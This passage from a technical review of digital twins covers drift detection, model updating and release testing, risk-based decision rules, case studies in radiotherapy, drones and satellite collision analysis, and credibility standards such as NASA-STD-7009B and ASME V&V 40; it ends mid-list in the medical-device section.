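A turbine that runs all year and is checked every hour undergoes 8,760 checks. A false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 88 false alarms a year. If the turbine really changes four times a year and each change raises one alarm, 96% of all alarms will be false, and operators may start to ignore them.

Raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 0.01% reduces false alarms to about one a year but delays the detection of real changes. Suppose wear shifts the prediction error by one standard deviation. If the hourly errors are independent and normal, the 1% threshold detects the shift after 17 hours on average, and the stricter one after about three weeks.

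Combining evidence over time avoids much of this trade-off. The average of 16 hourly errors has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single error, so the same shift is four times as large relative to the noise. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per average, there is a 54% chance of detecting the shift in the first 16-hour period, and false alarms occur about once in 18 years. The gain is smaller if successive errors are correlated, as they often are when a machine heats and cools slowly.

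Several standard methods detect drift by tracking a twin's prediction errors. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up successive errors, and an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives the most weight to recent ones, so small errors in the same direction eventually trigger an alarm. Both need little computation, but they respond only once predictions have become worse. Other detectors compare the distribution of recent data with that of older data and can respond sooner, though they may need many readings.

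Model-based detectors calculate how each new reading would change the model's parameters if training continued. While the system is stable, these changes vary around a steady average. If the system drifts, their average shifts, and the affected parameters can indicate which part of the model no longer fits.

This kind of alarm does not prove that the model is wrong. An engine that moves to a hotter airport produces different data even if the model predicts its temperatures there correctly. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the model again before changing it.

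### Recalibrate, correct or retrain?

If the mismatch is real, engineers should first rule out a sensor fault. When errors begin on the first flight after a mechanic replaces a thermometer, adjusting the twin would build the thermometer's fault into the model. If the sensors are sound, engineers can repair the model in three main ways.

| Repair | When it suits | Casing example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
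| Recalibration | the equations are right but a parameter has changed | a new fouling factor | the parameter absorbs an error with another cause |
| Discrepancy correction | the equations leave something out | a learned correction for a gas leak | the correction is hard to separate from the parameters |
| Retraining | a learned model no longer fits | further training on recent flights | the model gets worse in conditions that the new data do not cover |

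Recalibration needs the least data, and retraining usually needs the most. However, Chen and colleagues note that operating data may not show which repair is right, because all three can explain the same mismatch. A maintenance record or an inspection of the cooling passages may show this sooner than more operating data.

Even a simple recalibration can go wrong. Mertens and Denil tried to recover the crane's true top speed, 0.282 metres per second, from each of the 50 mismatched runs. When the search started from the model's wrong value, the estimates averaged 0.294, about 4% too high, with a standard deviation of 0.024, or 9% of the true speed. Recalibrating on a single run could therefore easily replace a 5% error with a larger one. When the search started 10% lower, the estimates averaged 0.279 with a standard deviation of 0.010. Mertens and Denil note that one could also just look up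 the highest measured speed.

If no parameter value restores the match, the system's structure may have changed, for instance because a cooling duct has broken. Engineers then need a different model, which is a harder problem that Mertens and Denil's method does not cover.

### Testing an update before release

An updated model can be worse than the one it replaces, so it needs a test before it influences decisions. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, keep two copies of the model. The live copy supports decisions while the software updates the idle one:

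1. A model-based detector raises a drift alarm.
2. The system collects a batch of new data, and the software trains the idle copy on it.
3. The system collects a second batch, which plays no part in the training.
4. Both copies predict the second batch. The idle copy replaces the live one only if its errors are lower by a statistically significant amount, at the 5% level.
5. After three failed attempts in a row, the system can stop and call for a human.

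The two-copy method was tested on a simulated 3D printer that melts metal with a laser. The twin predicts the temperature and depth of the molten pool and sets the laser's power, while the composition of the metal gradually changes. Without updates, the pool was deeper than the allowed maximum in 46% of time steps. Updating the model at every step reduced this to 18%, and the two-copy method to 15.5%.

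The improvement from 18% to 15.5% is modest, and the release test may not be the cause, because the two methods also differ in when they update the model and how much data they use. The controller was designed to keep the chance of exceeding the maximum at or below 5%, but even the best result, 15.5%, was about three times that limit, so the twin's stated uncertainty was still not reliable enough during the change.

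Testing also takes time. In a simpler simulated system, the change came at step 200, the alarm at step 207 and the new model at step 356. The old model stayed in control for about 150 steps after the software had detected a problem. Partly because of such delays, some methods that updated at every step kept that system within its limits more often than the two-copy method did. After the switch, the drift detector needed another 700 steps to learn the new model's normal data. The two-copy method assumes that no second major change follows soon after the first.

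How the software updates the model also affects later alarms. Chen and colleagues repeated the simpler simulation 30 times. When the software retrained the entire network, with the release test in place, the detector missed the next real change in 9 runs. When it adjusted only added parameters, about 1% of the network's total, the detector missed none and gave a false alarm in 3 runs. The release test made little difference to average accuracy, but it prevented some very poor results with full retraining.

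A safety-critical twin would need a stricter release test, because a model can be significantly better than its predecessor and still be too inaccurate. It should also have to meet the acceptance criterion for the decision it supports. Repeated attempts weaken the test too. At the 5% significance level, an update that is no better than the old model has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt and a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts.

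The test data should also include conditions that are rare in recent operation. In the printing simulation, the model that updated at every step worked well along straight sections but let the temperature overshoot when the printer started a new layer. Similarly, an engine twin updated mainly with data from cruising flight could get worse at predicting take-off. Engineers can guard against this by testing every release on a set of earlier take-offs and rig tests, as long as they remove cases that no longer represent the worn engine. They should also keep the previous model in case they have to withdraw the new one. The National Academies add that users need to know when a twin has changed and how its VVUQ results have changed.

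### When the twin shapes its own data

Decisions based on a twin's forecasts determine which data it receives next. Suppose an operator reduces thrust whenever the twin forecasts a casing temperature above 560 °C. If its forecasts at high thrust are too low, the casing will sometimes exceed 560 °C, and a thermometer may reveal the error. If they are too high, the operator reduces thrust unnecessarily, the casing stays cool and no measurement contradicts the forecast. In both cases, the twin receives few or no readings near 600 °C, so its accuracy there remains unknown until an emergency heats the casing to its limit.

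Maintenance has the same effect. If a twin predicts that a part will fail in 50 flights and the airline replaces it after 30, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

Updates based on such a narrow range of data can trigger alarms later. In one run of the printing simulation, the detector raised an alarm at step 4,871, although the metal had stopped changing at step 2,200. Chen and colleagues attribute the alarm to the update, which had used data from a small part of the print. The nozzle had since risen to heights that those data did not cover.

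Another problem arises when engineers test a twin on the same data they used to update it. In the fouling example, the prediction differed from the reading by 0.50 before the update, while the updated estimate of 1.25 differs from the same reading by only 0.25. The update would have halved the difference whether the reading was right or wrong.

Checking each prediction before the update avoids this reuse of data but can still miss a slowly drifting sensor. Suppose a thermometer fault raises the apparent fouling factor by 0.01 per flight while the real one stays the same. With K at 0.39, the filter follows the false trend, and the average prediction error settles at 0.026, only a fifth of its normal standard deviation. After 50 flights, the estimate is wrong by nearly 0.50. No single check would reveal this error, although one of the same size was obvious when it appeared in a single flight.

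### Independent evidence and what it costs

One remedy is to withhold a sensor from the updates and use it only for testing, but this makes the estimate less precise. With two independent sensors, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.10, the updated fouling factor would have an uncertainty of 0.058. Withholding one sensor would raise this to 0.071, an increase of 22%. The withheld sensor must also be independent of the others, because two thermometers from the same faulty batch may drift together and give readings that agree but are wrong.

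Planned tests can fill the gaps in the operating data. Engineers could run the engine on the ground at high thrust, with extra thermometers and a strict cut-off temperature, to check the forecasts closer to the limit. These tests use fuel, wear the engine, take it out of service and put it at some risk. Mertens and Denil point out that scheduled downtime is short and usually reserved for maintenance. The National Academies see value in twins that help choose which data to collect. Such a twin could help restrict tests to the conditions where a measurement would most affect a decision.

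Independent inspection provides evidence that does not come from the twin's sensors. A mechanic can measure the deposits in the cooling passages, test a thermometer against a reference, or examine a part that the airline replaced early. Such inspection takes labour and can cause faults. *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, from the US government laboratory PNNL, reports that more than 90% of transmitters in nuclear plants stay within their calibration limits for a full fuel cycle. Recalibrating them all adds unnecessary work and sometimes damages them, for example through pressure surges.

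A report in the files of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes how plants can use online monitoring to recalibrate safety-related transmitters when they need it instead of at fixed intervals. This reduces unnecessary inspections. But monitoring that only compares sensors with each other cannot detect a drift they all share, so some checks against an outside reference are still necessary.

### When validity is lost

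Between an alarm and the release of a tested update, the operator needs a way to run the system without relying on the twin. A printer may be able to stop and wait for a human, but an aircraft in flight has to keep its engines running. For the casing, the fallback could be the fixed thrust limit and inspection schedule that applied before the twin was introduced. The fallback should not depend on the suspect model or sensor, and engineers need to confirm that it is still safe for a worn engine.

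Frequent false alarms make even a good fallback disruptive. If each one put the power-station turbine on reduced output for six hours, 88 a year would take up 528 hours, or 6% of the year. Managers might then be tempted to raise the threshold or switch off the alarm, so the choice of threshold should account for the disruption the fallback causes.

Engineers should also decide in advance what has to happen before the operator can rely on the twin again. Someone has to find out what caused the alarm, and the twin has to pass its release test. The test alone is not enough, because a model that has adjusted to a faulty thermometer will match that thermometer's next readings very well.

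## Does quantified uncertainty lead to better decisions?

Even when a forecast is current and well tested and has sound error bars, someone still has to choose a rule for turning the forecast and its uncertainty into an action. The 1% break-even point for the turbine casing was a simple rule for choosing whether to run the engine or shut it down. Most decisions involve more than two options, such as many thrust settings or radiation doses.

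### Choosing a decision rule

Let u be the decision, C(u) its cost and Y(u) the uncertain result, such as the casing's peak temperature at thrust setting u. A common rule puts a limit on the failure probability:

minimise C(u), subject to P(Y(u) > 600 °C) ≤ p_max

The operator picks the cheapest option whose chance of overheating stays within the cap.

Robust optimisation uses no probabilities. Engineers list the conditions ξ that the decision has to withstand, and choose the option whose worst result is the least bad:

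minimise over u the largest value of Y(u, ξ)

The list entirely determines how cautious this rule is. Every useful thrust setting may look unacceptable if the list includes a blocked cooling duct, but the rule offers no protection against a blocked duct if the list leaves it out.

The superquantile, also known as conditional value-at-risk, is the average of the worst outcomes. For a level α, let Q be the value that a fraction α of outcomes do not exceed. Then

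superquantile = Q + E[max(0, Y − Q)] ÷ (1 − α)

With α = 0.8, this is the average of the worst 20%. Suppose a twin forecasts ten equally likely peak temperatures for each of two thrust schedules. (A real engine would need far lower risks.)

| Schedule | Peak temperatures (°C) | Average | Chance of exceeding 600 °C | Superquantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 540, 550, 555, 560, 565, 570, 575, 580, 604, 608 | 571 °C | 20% | 606 °C |
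| B | 500, 510, 515, 520, 525, 530, 535, 540, 620, 700 | 550 °C | 20% | 660 °C |

For schedule A, Q is 580 °C and the two worst outcomes exceed it by 24 and 28 °C, so the superquantile is 580 + 5.2 ÷ 0.2 = 606 °C. A cap on the failure probability does not distinguish between the schedules. B has the lower average, but A has the lower superquantile because B's failures are much more severe. The right ranking depends on the casing. If 604 °C shortens its life slightly and 700 °C bursts it, A is better. If any temperature above the limit destroys the engine, the two schedules are equally dangerous and B's lower average may matter more.

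The buffered probability of failure, calculated earlier for the casing, reverses the superquantile calculation, starting from a limit and finding a probability. The superquantile is also easier to use in software that searches for the best decision, because it changes gradually, whereas a count of failures jumps whenever an outcome crosses the limit. However, the superquantile depends on the far tail of the distribution, where engineers usually have the least evidence.

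### When to measure before acting

Sometimes the best decision is to gather more information. The value of a measurement is the lowest expected loss without it, minus the average of the lowest expected losses after each possible result. A measurement that could not change the decision has no value, even if it greatly reduces the uncertainty.

The completed casing forecast was 572 °C with a standard uncertainty of 15 °C, which gave a 3.1% chance of overheating. If a shutdown costs 1 unit and a failure costs 100, running the engine costs 3.1 units on average, so the operator shuts it down and pays 1. Now suppose a test under hotter conditions could remove the 10 °C of uncertainty due to extrapolation. The remaining uncertainty would be 11.2 °C, and the operator could run the engine if the revised forecast were below 574 °C, which has a 58% chance of happening. Averaged over all outcomes, shutdowns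 in the other 42% of cases would cost 0.42 units and the remaining risk of failure would cost 0.14. The expected cost would fall from 1 unit to 0.56, so the test is worth doing if it costs less than 0.44 units, including any cost of waiting for the result.

The same calculation for the 5 °C uncertainty in the rig correction gives a value of about 0.06. The hotter test is worth more than seven times as much, although it removes only twice as many degrees of uncertainty. These values are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. If the twin's error bars are much too narrow, the calculation will also undervalue the measurement that would reveal the error.

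### A twin that plans radiotherapy

*Predictive Digital Twin for Optimizing Patient-Specific Radiotherapy Regimens under Uncertainty* (Chaudhuri, Pash and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the most complete examples of a twin built around these ideas. The twin is designed for high-grade glioma, an aggressive brain cancer. After surgery, patients usually receive 60 gray of radiation (the gray is the unit of absorbed dose) in 30 daily doses of 2 gray over six weeks, but their tumours respond very differently to this schedule.

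The twin's model tracks the number of tumour cells, N, which grows according to

dN/dt = ρN × (1 − N/K)

Here ρ is the growth rate and K is the largest number of cells the tissue can sustain. Each treatment with dose u multiplies N by the surviving fraction

S = 0.82 × exp(−au − bu²)

The factor 0.82 represents chemotherapy, *a* measures the tumour's sensitivity to radiation, and *b* is a tenth of *a*. The growth rate, capacity, initial size and sensitivity are uncertain. The twin starts with prior distributions from published patient data and updates them with three MRI scans: one just after surgery, one on day 20 before radiotherapy begins, and one on day 27 after a week of standard doses. It then sets a daily dose between 0 and 10 gray for each of the remaining five weeks.

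The quantity of interest is the time until the tumour grows back past its size before radiotherapy, capped at 132 days. For each candidate schedule, the software draws 5,000 sets of parameters, runs the model with each set and averages the shortest 5% of times. It selects schedules that maximise this average, a superquantile with α = 0.95, under total dose limits from 40 to 100 gray. The doctor and patient get a range of plans that trade tumour control against radiation dose.

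Chaudhuri and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated patients. At the same total dose as standard care (60 gray), the optimised plans increased the superquantile by a median of about six days. The gain was 2.4 days for the 16 patients whose tumours returned fastest and 7 days for the 62 in the middle group. The other 22 were already at or near the 132-day maximum. The twin could instead match standard care to within a day while reducing the total dose by a median of 10 gray, or 16.7%.

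The study treated no real patients, and its simulation favoured the twin. The simulated tumours obeyed the same equations as the twin, so there was no model discrepancy. The reported gains are improvements in the twin's own forecast of bad outcomes, which is also the quantity it optimised. The study compared the twin with standard care, not with a twin that optimised the doses from a single best estimate, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from quantifying uncertainty and how much from tailoring the schedule.

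The recommended schedule also depends on how the twin measures toxicity. It treats toxicity as proportional to total dose, but the bu² term makes large doses kill more cells per gray. With a = 0.05, two weeks at 2 gray a day leave 30% of the cells alive, ignoring growth and chemotherapy. One week at 4 gray a day followed by a week off leaves 25%, for the same total of 20 gray. The optimisation therefore tended to produce schedules with a few large doses. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that such schedules may do more damage to the nervous system, which their objective does not account for, and say that a clinical trial would be needed to establish any benefit.

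Chaudhuri and Willcox extend the framework in their 2026 review, using a tumour twin to illustrate how detailed three-dimensional models could be combined with simpler ones like this to make the risk calculations computationally feasible. That addresses the simplicity of the biology but not the lack of patient outcomes. In *Survey and perspective on verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification of digital twins* (2025), Sel, Hawkins-Daarud and colleagues report that uncertainty quantification is often missing altogether from the wider field of medical modelling.

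### A drone that flies more gently when damaged

Kapteyn, Pretorius and Willcox (2020) used real hardware for part of their demonstration in *A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale*. Their twin represents the structure of a small fixed-wing drone. They detached the drone's wings and mounted them upside down in a laboratory. To calibrate the twin, they measured the wings' dimensions, loaded a wing tip to see how far it bent, and then pulled the tip down and released it to record the vibrations. The bending test showed that the carbon-fibre skin was about 0.7% stiffer than the design value and greatly reduced the uncertainty in its stiffness.

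The flight itself was simulated. The twin received noisy readings from 24 strain gauges near two regions of the right wing where damage might occur. For each region, it estimated whether the material had lost 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of its stiffness, accounting for the uncertainty that remained after the laboratory calibration. Before each turn, it chose between a tight turn, which loads the wing with three times the drone's weight, and a gentler one, which loads it with twice the drone's weight. The tight turn is faster but more likely to worsen the damage.

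Kapteyn and colleagues computed the decision rule before the mission by weighing expected speed against expected strain. Under this rule, the drone turns tightly until the first region has lost at least 60% of its stiffness, then switches to gentle turns. In the simulated mission, the twin switched within two time steps of the true damage reaching that threshold. The researchers had deliberately made the damage develop differently from the twin's prediction, which made this a harder test than the one with simulated tumours.

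The twin's estimate of damage in the second region remained quite uncertain, but this did no harm because damage there had little effect on the wing's strength and the decision rule did not use it. Extra gauges in that region would have narrowed the error bars without changing any of the turns.

The hardware results therefore support the calibration, but the decision was shown only in simulation, for one illustrative mission. The simulation did not compare the drone with one that used a best estimate without its uncertainty. Kapteyn and colleagues list model discrepancy, sensor placement and computing cost as open problems. The formal check of a similar drone twin, described earlier, did not test whether the choice of manoeuvre was better.

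### Do people use the uncertainty they are given?

In both of these twins, the software handles the probabilities. Where a person makes the decision, an uncertainty estimate helps only if that person uses it well. Joslyn and LeClerc studied this in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012). Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company, deciding each night whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if they froze. Some saw only a forecast of the overnight low, and others also saw an estimate of its uncertainty.

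Participants who saw the uncertainty made better decisions overall. They salted more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it was not, and they trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, people with single-number forecasts grew more reluctant to act than those who knew the uncertainty. Advice alone did not improve decisions, but advice combined with the uncertainty estimate led to the best decisions.

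The standard deviation of a forecast can change the decision. If salting costs a sixth as much as the penalty, it pays whenever the chance of freezing is above 17%. A forecast low of 2 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C gives a 16% chance of freezing, so the manager should not salt. With a standard deviation of 3 °C, the chance is 25%, and the manager should salt.

Road salting is an encouraging but easy case. The costs are known, similar decisions recur every night, and no one's career depends on a single decision. An engineer with an ambiguous alert about one engine has none of these advantages. Evidence from engineers, operators and clinicians using twins is much thinner. Sel and colleagues expect that leaving uncertainty unquantified may stop physicians from acting on a model at all, because they cannot judge how far to trust it. This fits the finding about trust, but it is not an experimental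 result. In the Columbia accident, managers heard that there was "a lot of uncertainty" and did nothing, so how people are told about uncertainty probably matters as much as whether they are told.

### When worse data make a collision look less likely

The most serious counterexample comes from satellite operations, where poor data can lower a correctly calculated collision probability enough to reassure an operator. Operators routinely calculate the chance that a satellite will hit another object during a close approach, and NASA normally carries out an avoidance manoeuvre if that chance is above 1 in 10,000.

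Suppose a satellite and a piece of debris collide if their centres pass within R = 10 metres of each other. Tracking data give a best estimate D of the distance between them at closest approach. The error has a standard deviation of S in each of the two directions that matter. If S is much larger than R, the probability of collision is approximately

P ≈ R² ÷ (2S²) × exp(−D² ÷ (2S²))

| Standard deviation S | Best estimate is a direct hit | Best estimate is a 200-metre miss |
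|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2.0% | 0.0007% |
| 141 m | 0.25% | 0.092% |
| 1,000 m | 0.005% | 0.005% |

With an uncertainty of 1,000 metres, the calculated risk is 1 in 20,000 even if the best estimate is a direct hit. That is below the threshold, so the operator would do nothing. With better tracking and the same best estimate, the risk would be 2% and the operator would move the satellite. Analysts call this probability dilution. The uncertainty spreads the probability over such a large area that hardly any falls inside a circle 10 metres in radius. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) makes the same point with a simpler model, in which enough noise makes a satellite look safe even when the measured position lies inside the collision zone.

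Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) explain the error in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*. If a faulty thruster pushed one of the satellites in a random direction, a stronger push would make a collision less likely. But poor tracking changes only what the operator knows, not whether the objects will collide. Because probabilities have to add up to 100%, any probability not assigned to "collision" goes to "no collision", as if the operator had evidence of safety.

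They call this false confidence and prove that it arises whenever a continuous probability distribution describes uncertainty about a fixed quantity, not only for satellites. A small enough region around the true value receives very little probability, so the false statement that the value lies outside that region almost always receives a high probability. Balch and colleagues conclude that probability is the wrong way to represent this kind of uncertainty.

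That conclusion is stronger than is necessary for most twins. The theorem covers many false statements that are of no interest, such as the claim that the casing's peak temperature is not within a thousandth of a degree of its true value. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts have to check case by case whether the theorem affects a statement that matters. The danger is greatest when only a small, bounded range of outcomes counts as failure. The casing fails at any temperature above 600 °C, so if the forecast is below that limit, more uncertainty always raises the calculated risk towards 50%. But a twin that warns of damaging vibration within a narrow band of engine speeds could have the same problem as the satellites.

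How often would the usual rule miss a real collision? For two objects heading for a direct hit, the chance that the calculated probability reaches a threshold t is about

1 − 2t × (S ÷ R)²

With the threshold of 4.4 in 10,000 that Balch and colleagues examined, the detection rate is 91% when the uncertainty S is 10 times the combined radius R, 65% when S is 20 times R, and zero when S is more than about 34 times R. For objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, no collision can trigger the alarm until the uncertainty falls below about 170 metres, and uncertainties of hundreds of metres are common.

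### The remedies, and what they would cost

Balch and colleagues propose drawing a region around each object's estimated position that is large enough to contain the true position with high confidence. The operator manoeuvres if the two regions overlap, allowing for the objects' size. Regions that extend four standard deviations each have about 99.9% confidence, and the rate of collisions over many encounters cannot exceed 0.23% if the errors are normal and unbiased. Poor data make the regions larger, so greater uncertainty now makes a manoeuvre more likely. An overlap does not mean that a collision is likely, and Balch and colleagues advise operators to collect more tracking data before manoeuvring if there is time.

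Salvatore Alfano proposed a milder remedy, which is to calculate the highest probability that any level of uncertainty could give for the same estimated distance. For the 200-metre miss, this maximum is 0.092%, shown in the middle row of the table. Satcat's *Pc Dilution* describes a commercial tracking service that reports this maximum beside the ordinary probability.

In *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025), Elkantassi and colleagues prefer to estimate the miss distance, with a confidence interval, rather than the collision probability. If the tracking is poor, the interval is wide and may include zero, in which case the operator can see that a collision has not been ruled out. They also find that the usual collision probability tends to be too low, because measurement noise tends to make two objects look farther apart than they are. They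 compared the two methods on 76,225 real encounters supplied by NASA.

NASA's operational analysts agree about the effect but draw a different conclusion. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman accept that a low collision probability caused by poor data does not guarantee safety. They compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not side by side, but nobody has shown that they are far apart. They still recommend treating such a probability like any other.

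They argue that operators should move a satellite only when there is positive evidence of danger, because a manoeuvre uses fuel, interrupts the mission and can itself go wrong, for example if a thruster sticks. They add that operators already accept a much larger risk from debris too small to track. In *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, Hejduk and Snow (2024) estimate that about 92% of potentially fatal objects in low orbit are untracked.

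The rest of the argument is about workload. Hejduk and Snow counted encounters between October 2018 and December 2023 for 28 spacecraft. These are the yearly rates per spacecraft one day before closest approach:

| Lowest altitude of orbit | Alarms under the usual rule | Extra alarms from the maximum probability | Overlaps of three-standard-deviation regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–800 km | 1.1 | 1.1 | 78 |
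| 350–500 km | 7.8 | 3.5 | 247 |

The maximum-probability rule would add a few alarms a year, which Hejduk and Snow think operators could probably handle. The overlap rule would require a manoeuvre every few days, or more often than every other day in the lower orbits. Most operators could not or would not manoeuvre that often.

The comparison with untracked debris is weaker than the workload argument, because being unable to avoid untracked debris doesn't justify ignoring objects that operators can avoid. But it is reasonable to ask how much each manoeuvre reduces the risk. If only 1 in 20,000 such encounters would end in a collision, operators would have to move satellites about 20,000 times to prevent one.

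The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hejduk and colleagues ask how many encounters like this one end in a collision, which may well be very few, while Balch and colleagues ask how many real collisions the rule would catch, which may be none when the data are poor. Even the first answer is uncertain, because adding up the calculated probabilities may not give the true long-term frequency of collisions, as Morris, Hejduk and Newman concede in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*.

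Hejduk and Snow describe a way to combine the two questions. If a satellite has a 4 in 10,000 chance of being hit by a trackable object over its lifetime, and a decision rule would catch 90% of those collisions, the remaining risk is 4 in 100,000. Operators could calculate the remaining risk for each rule and compare the reduction with the number of manoeuvres the rule would require. The equivalent for a digital twin in any field is to test how often its alarm rule would catch a real failure with the quality of data it will have in service, before relying on a low calculated probability of failure.

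### How strong is the evidence?

There is good mathematical reason to expect quantified uncertainty to help. If the probabilities are right, a decision-maker who uses them properly will do at least as well, on average, as one who ignores them. Tests are needed to show whether real twins produce good enough probabilities and whether people and software use them properly.

Few studies so far could have shown whether quantified uncertainty leads to better decisions. The review cited by Chen and colleagues found that few close the loop, and without a twin that affects its counterpart, a study cannot show that the twin improves decisions about that counterpart. Closing the loop is not enough either, since the simulated 3D-printing twin did so and still exceeded its depth limit far more often than intended.

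Willcox and Segundo, in *The role of computational science in digital twins*, agree that publicity about twins outweighs the evidence of success. Their judgement carries some weight because Willcox chaired the National Academies committee and co-wrote the tumour and drone studies, and has no obvious reason to play down the field's achievements. Willcox and Segundo add that continual VVUQ is not yet computationally feasible for twins that must update in real time, so the best-tested examples may be a poor guide to the most demanding ones.

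A convincing study would compare decisions made without a twin, with a twin's best estimate alone, and with the estimate and its uncertainty, and would judge them by what happened to the physical system, not by the twin's forecast. If times to progression had a standard deviation of 60 days, a medical trial would need roughly 1,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of six days. Satellite encounters are frequent enough for operators to measure the drawbacks of a cautious rule within a few years. Collisions are too rare for operators to observe the rule's benefit directly, so they have to calculate it.

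## How much evidence do different fields require?

A twin that helps an airline choose between two inspection dates needs less evidence than one that is the sole basis for deciding whether an engine may run close to its temperature limit. The evidence required grows with the model's influence on the decision and the harm a wrong decision would do. ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), a standard for medical devices known as V&V 40, states this principle explicitly, and NASA follows the same one. Nuclear regulators applied it in advance to one very serious kind of accident. The fields differ less in this principle than in how they express the requirement and who decides whether a model has met it.

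### Spaceflight

Aircraft makers can reduce the risk of relying on models by flying a new design for many hours. Many of NASA's systems are one of a kind, and NASA explains in its 2026 handbook that it depends on models more than most industries do because it can rarely test a complete system in the conditions the system will face.

*NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, describes how NASA came to write its standard after the Columbia accident. In January 2004, an internal team called for a standard and suggested that models of NASA's systems should be "continually updated and validated against experimental and operational data", which is close to the idea of a digital twin. In July 2005, a separate task group criticised the models NASA was using to return the shuttle to flight. NASA had spent tens of millions of dollars on them but left planning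 verification and validation to the end. Several of the models fed into one another, so the uncertainty in one compounded the uncertainty in the next, and nobody had analysed their sensitivity to the inputs.

The first permanent version of the standard appeared in 2008, and the current one, NASA-STD-7009B, in March 2024. Its 43 requirements apply to all kinds of models, so they specify what analysts must record and report, but leave the technical methods to specialist guides. These include ASME's V&V 10 for solid mechanics and V&V 20 for fluid flow and heat transfer, which is the source of the −12 ± 10 °C estimate for the casing model. Blattnig and colleagues found that the guides available when they started, including ASME's for solid mechanics, contained advice but no requirements.

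The NASA standard includes a sample matrix for deciding how strictly a project should apply it:

| Model's influence | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | optional | project decides | in full | in full | in full |
| Significant | optional | project decides | project decides | in full | in full |
| Moderate | optional | project decides | project decides | project decides | in full |
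| Minor | optional | optional | optional | project decides | project decides |
| Negligible | optional | optional | optional | optional | project decides |

"Catastrophic" includes death and permanent disability. A model's influence is "controlling" if there are no data from the real system or a similar one in comparable conditions, and no other model to consult. It is "negligible" if there are ample flight or test data from the real system. The casing forecast is for a flight hotter than any test, and a burst casing could kill people, so the twin belongs in the top right corner. If the operator had measured the same casing on many equally hot flights, the twin would have much less influence and the project could decide how much of the standard to apply.

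The matrix has become stricter since the 2008 sample, which left a model with negligible influence outside the standard's scope even if the decision could be catastrophic. However, the standard is binding only where a programme or other NASA directive cites it. NASA highly recommends it for critical decisions elsewhere.

### NASA's scores from 0 to 4

Analysts grade the evidence for a model on eleven factors, each from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. Five cover the model's development: the origin of its data, verification, validation, technical review and management. The other six cover a particular use of the model: how closely that use matches approved and earlier uses, the origin of the inputs, uncertainty, sensitivity to the inputs, technical review and management. The 2024 version separates the two groups because one team may develop a model and another use it years later.

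The levels for validation and uncertainty are as follows.

| Level | Validation | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's concept suits a clearly stated problem | Analysts have identified sources of uncertainty in the inputs and described them in words |
| 2 | Results compare favourably with measurements from a representative system, for at least some important quantities | Analysts have put numbers on most sources, classified them correctly (for example, as aleatory or epistemic) and carried them through the model by simplified methods |
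| 3 | Results compare favourably with the real system in a representative environment, across much of its operating range, for all important quantities | Most outputs have numerical uncertainties that include all known sources |
| 4 | Results compare favourably with the real system in its operating environment, across the whole range, for every quantity | All outputs have a statistical analysis, after rigorous and validated propagation of all known sources |

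A comparison with a more detailed model can also count towards validation levels 2 to 4, if that model has reached the same level.

The casing model would probably score 2 for validation, because its main test used a different casing and an artificial gas supply. It could score 3 for uncertainty, because the forecast of 572 °C with a standard uncertainty of 15 °C includes every known source. A 4 would be hard to defend, since 10 °C of that uncertainty is an expert's allowance for untested conditions. The forecast also could not score 4 for the match between its present and approved uses, because that level requires the present use to lie inside the domain of validation.

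NASA sets no minimum score. Each project records its own thresholds, and analysts must report both the scores and any shortfall to the people making the decision. The standard advises against combining scores, because a good average could hide a 0 for validation.

Some of the reporting rules address the failures in the Columbia briefing. If analysts use a model outside its tested range, they must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this is likely to affect the results. They must also report their qualifications and experience. Under these rules, managers would have seen that the foam was 400 times larger than Crater's test pieces and that the engineer had used the equation only twice before.

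### AI models in NASA's 2026 handbook

The handbook, approved in February 2026, contains guidance on AI models. A machine-learning surrogate used for a critical decision has to pass the same credibility and risk assessments as any other model.

NASA considers the training data perhaps the most important evidence. Analysts should show, where applicable, that the data:

- are sufficient to fit every parameter with the confidence the application needs
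- include abnormal conditions as well as normal ones
- do not contain coincidental patterns that the model could mistake for real relationships
- are not so clean that the model fails on noisy readings in service.

The requirement about parameters could be difficult to meet for neural networks. They often have more parameters than training examples, so their developers cannot show that the data determine each parameter. The handbook also recommends testing the network's predictions on independent data, which is more practical.

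The handbook warns that a model's developers may publish its parameters but not its training data, which can make a proper evaluation difficult or impossible. A company buying a twin therefore has reason to require access to the training data in the contract. Chatbots that only help an engineer with other tasks generally fall outside the standard because they do not predict how a real system will behave.

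### Medical devices

Under V&V 40, manufacturers should decide how much evidence they need before they collect it. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* applies this approach to the metal plates that surgeons use to hold broken ribs together. The process has five main steps.

1. **State the question.** The study's first question is whether a design change, such as a different number of holes, makes a plate perform worse than the existing design in a standard bending test.
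2. **Define the context of use.** This is the model's exact role in answering the question. In one context, the model compares a modified plate with the existing one. In another, it predicts the performance of new shapes, such as pre-contoured plates with eight holes.
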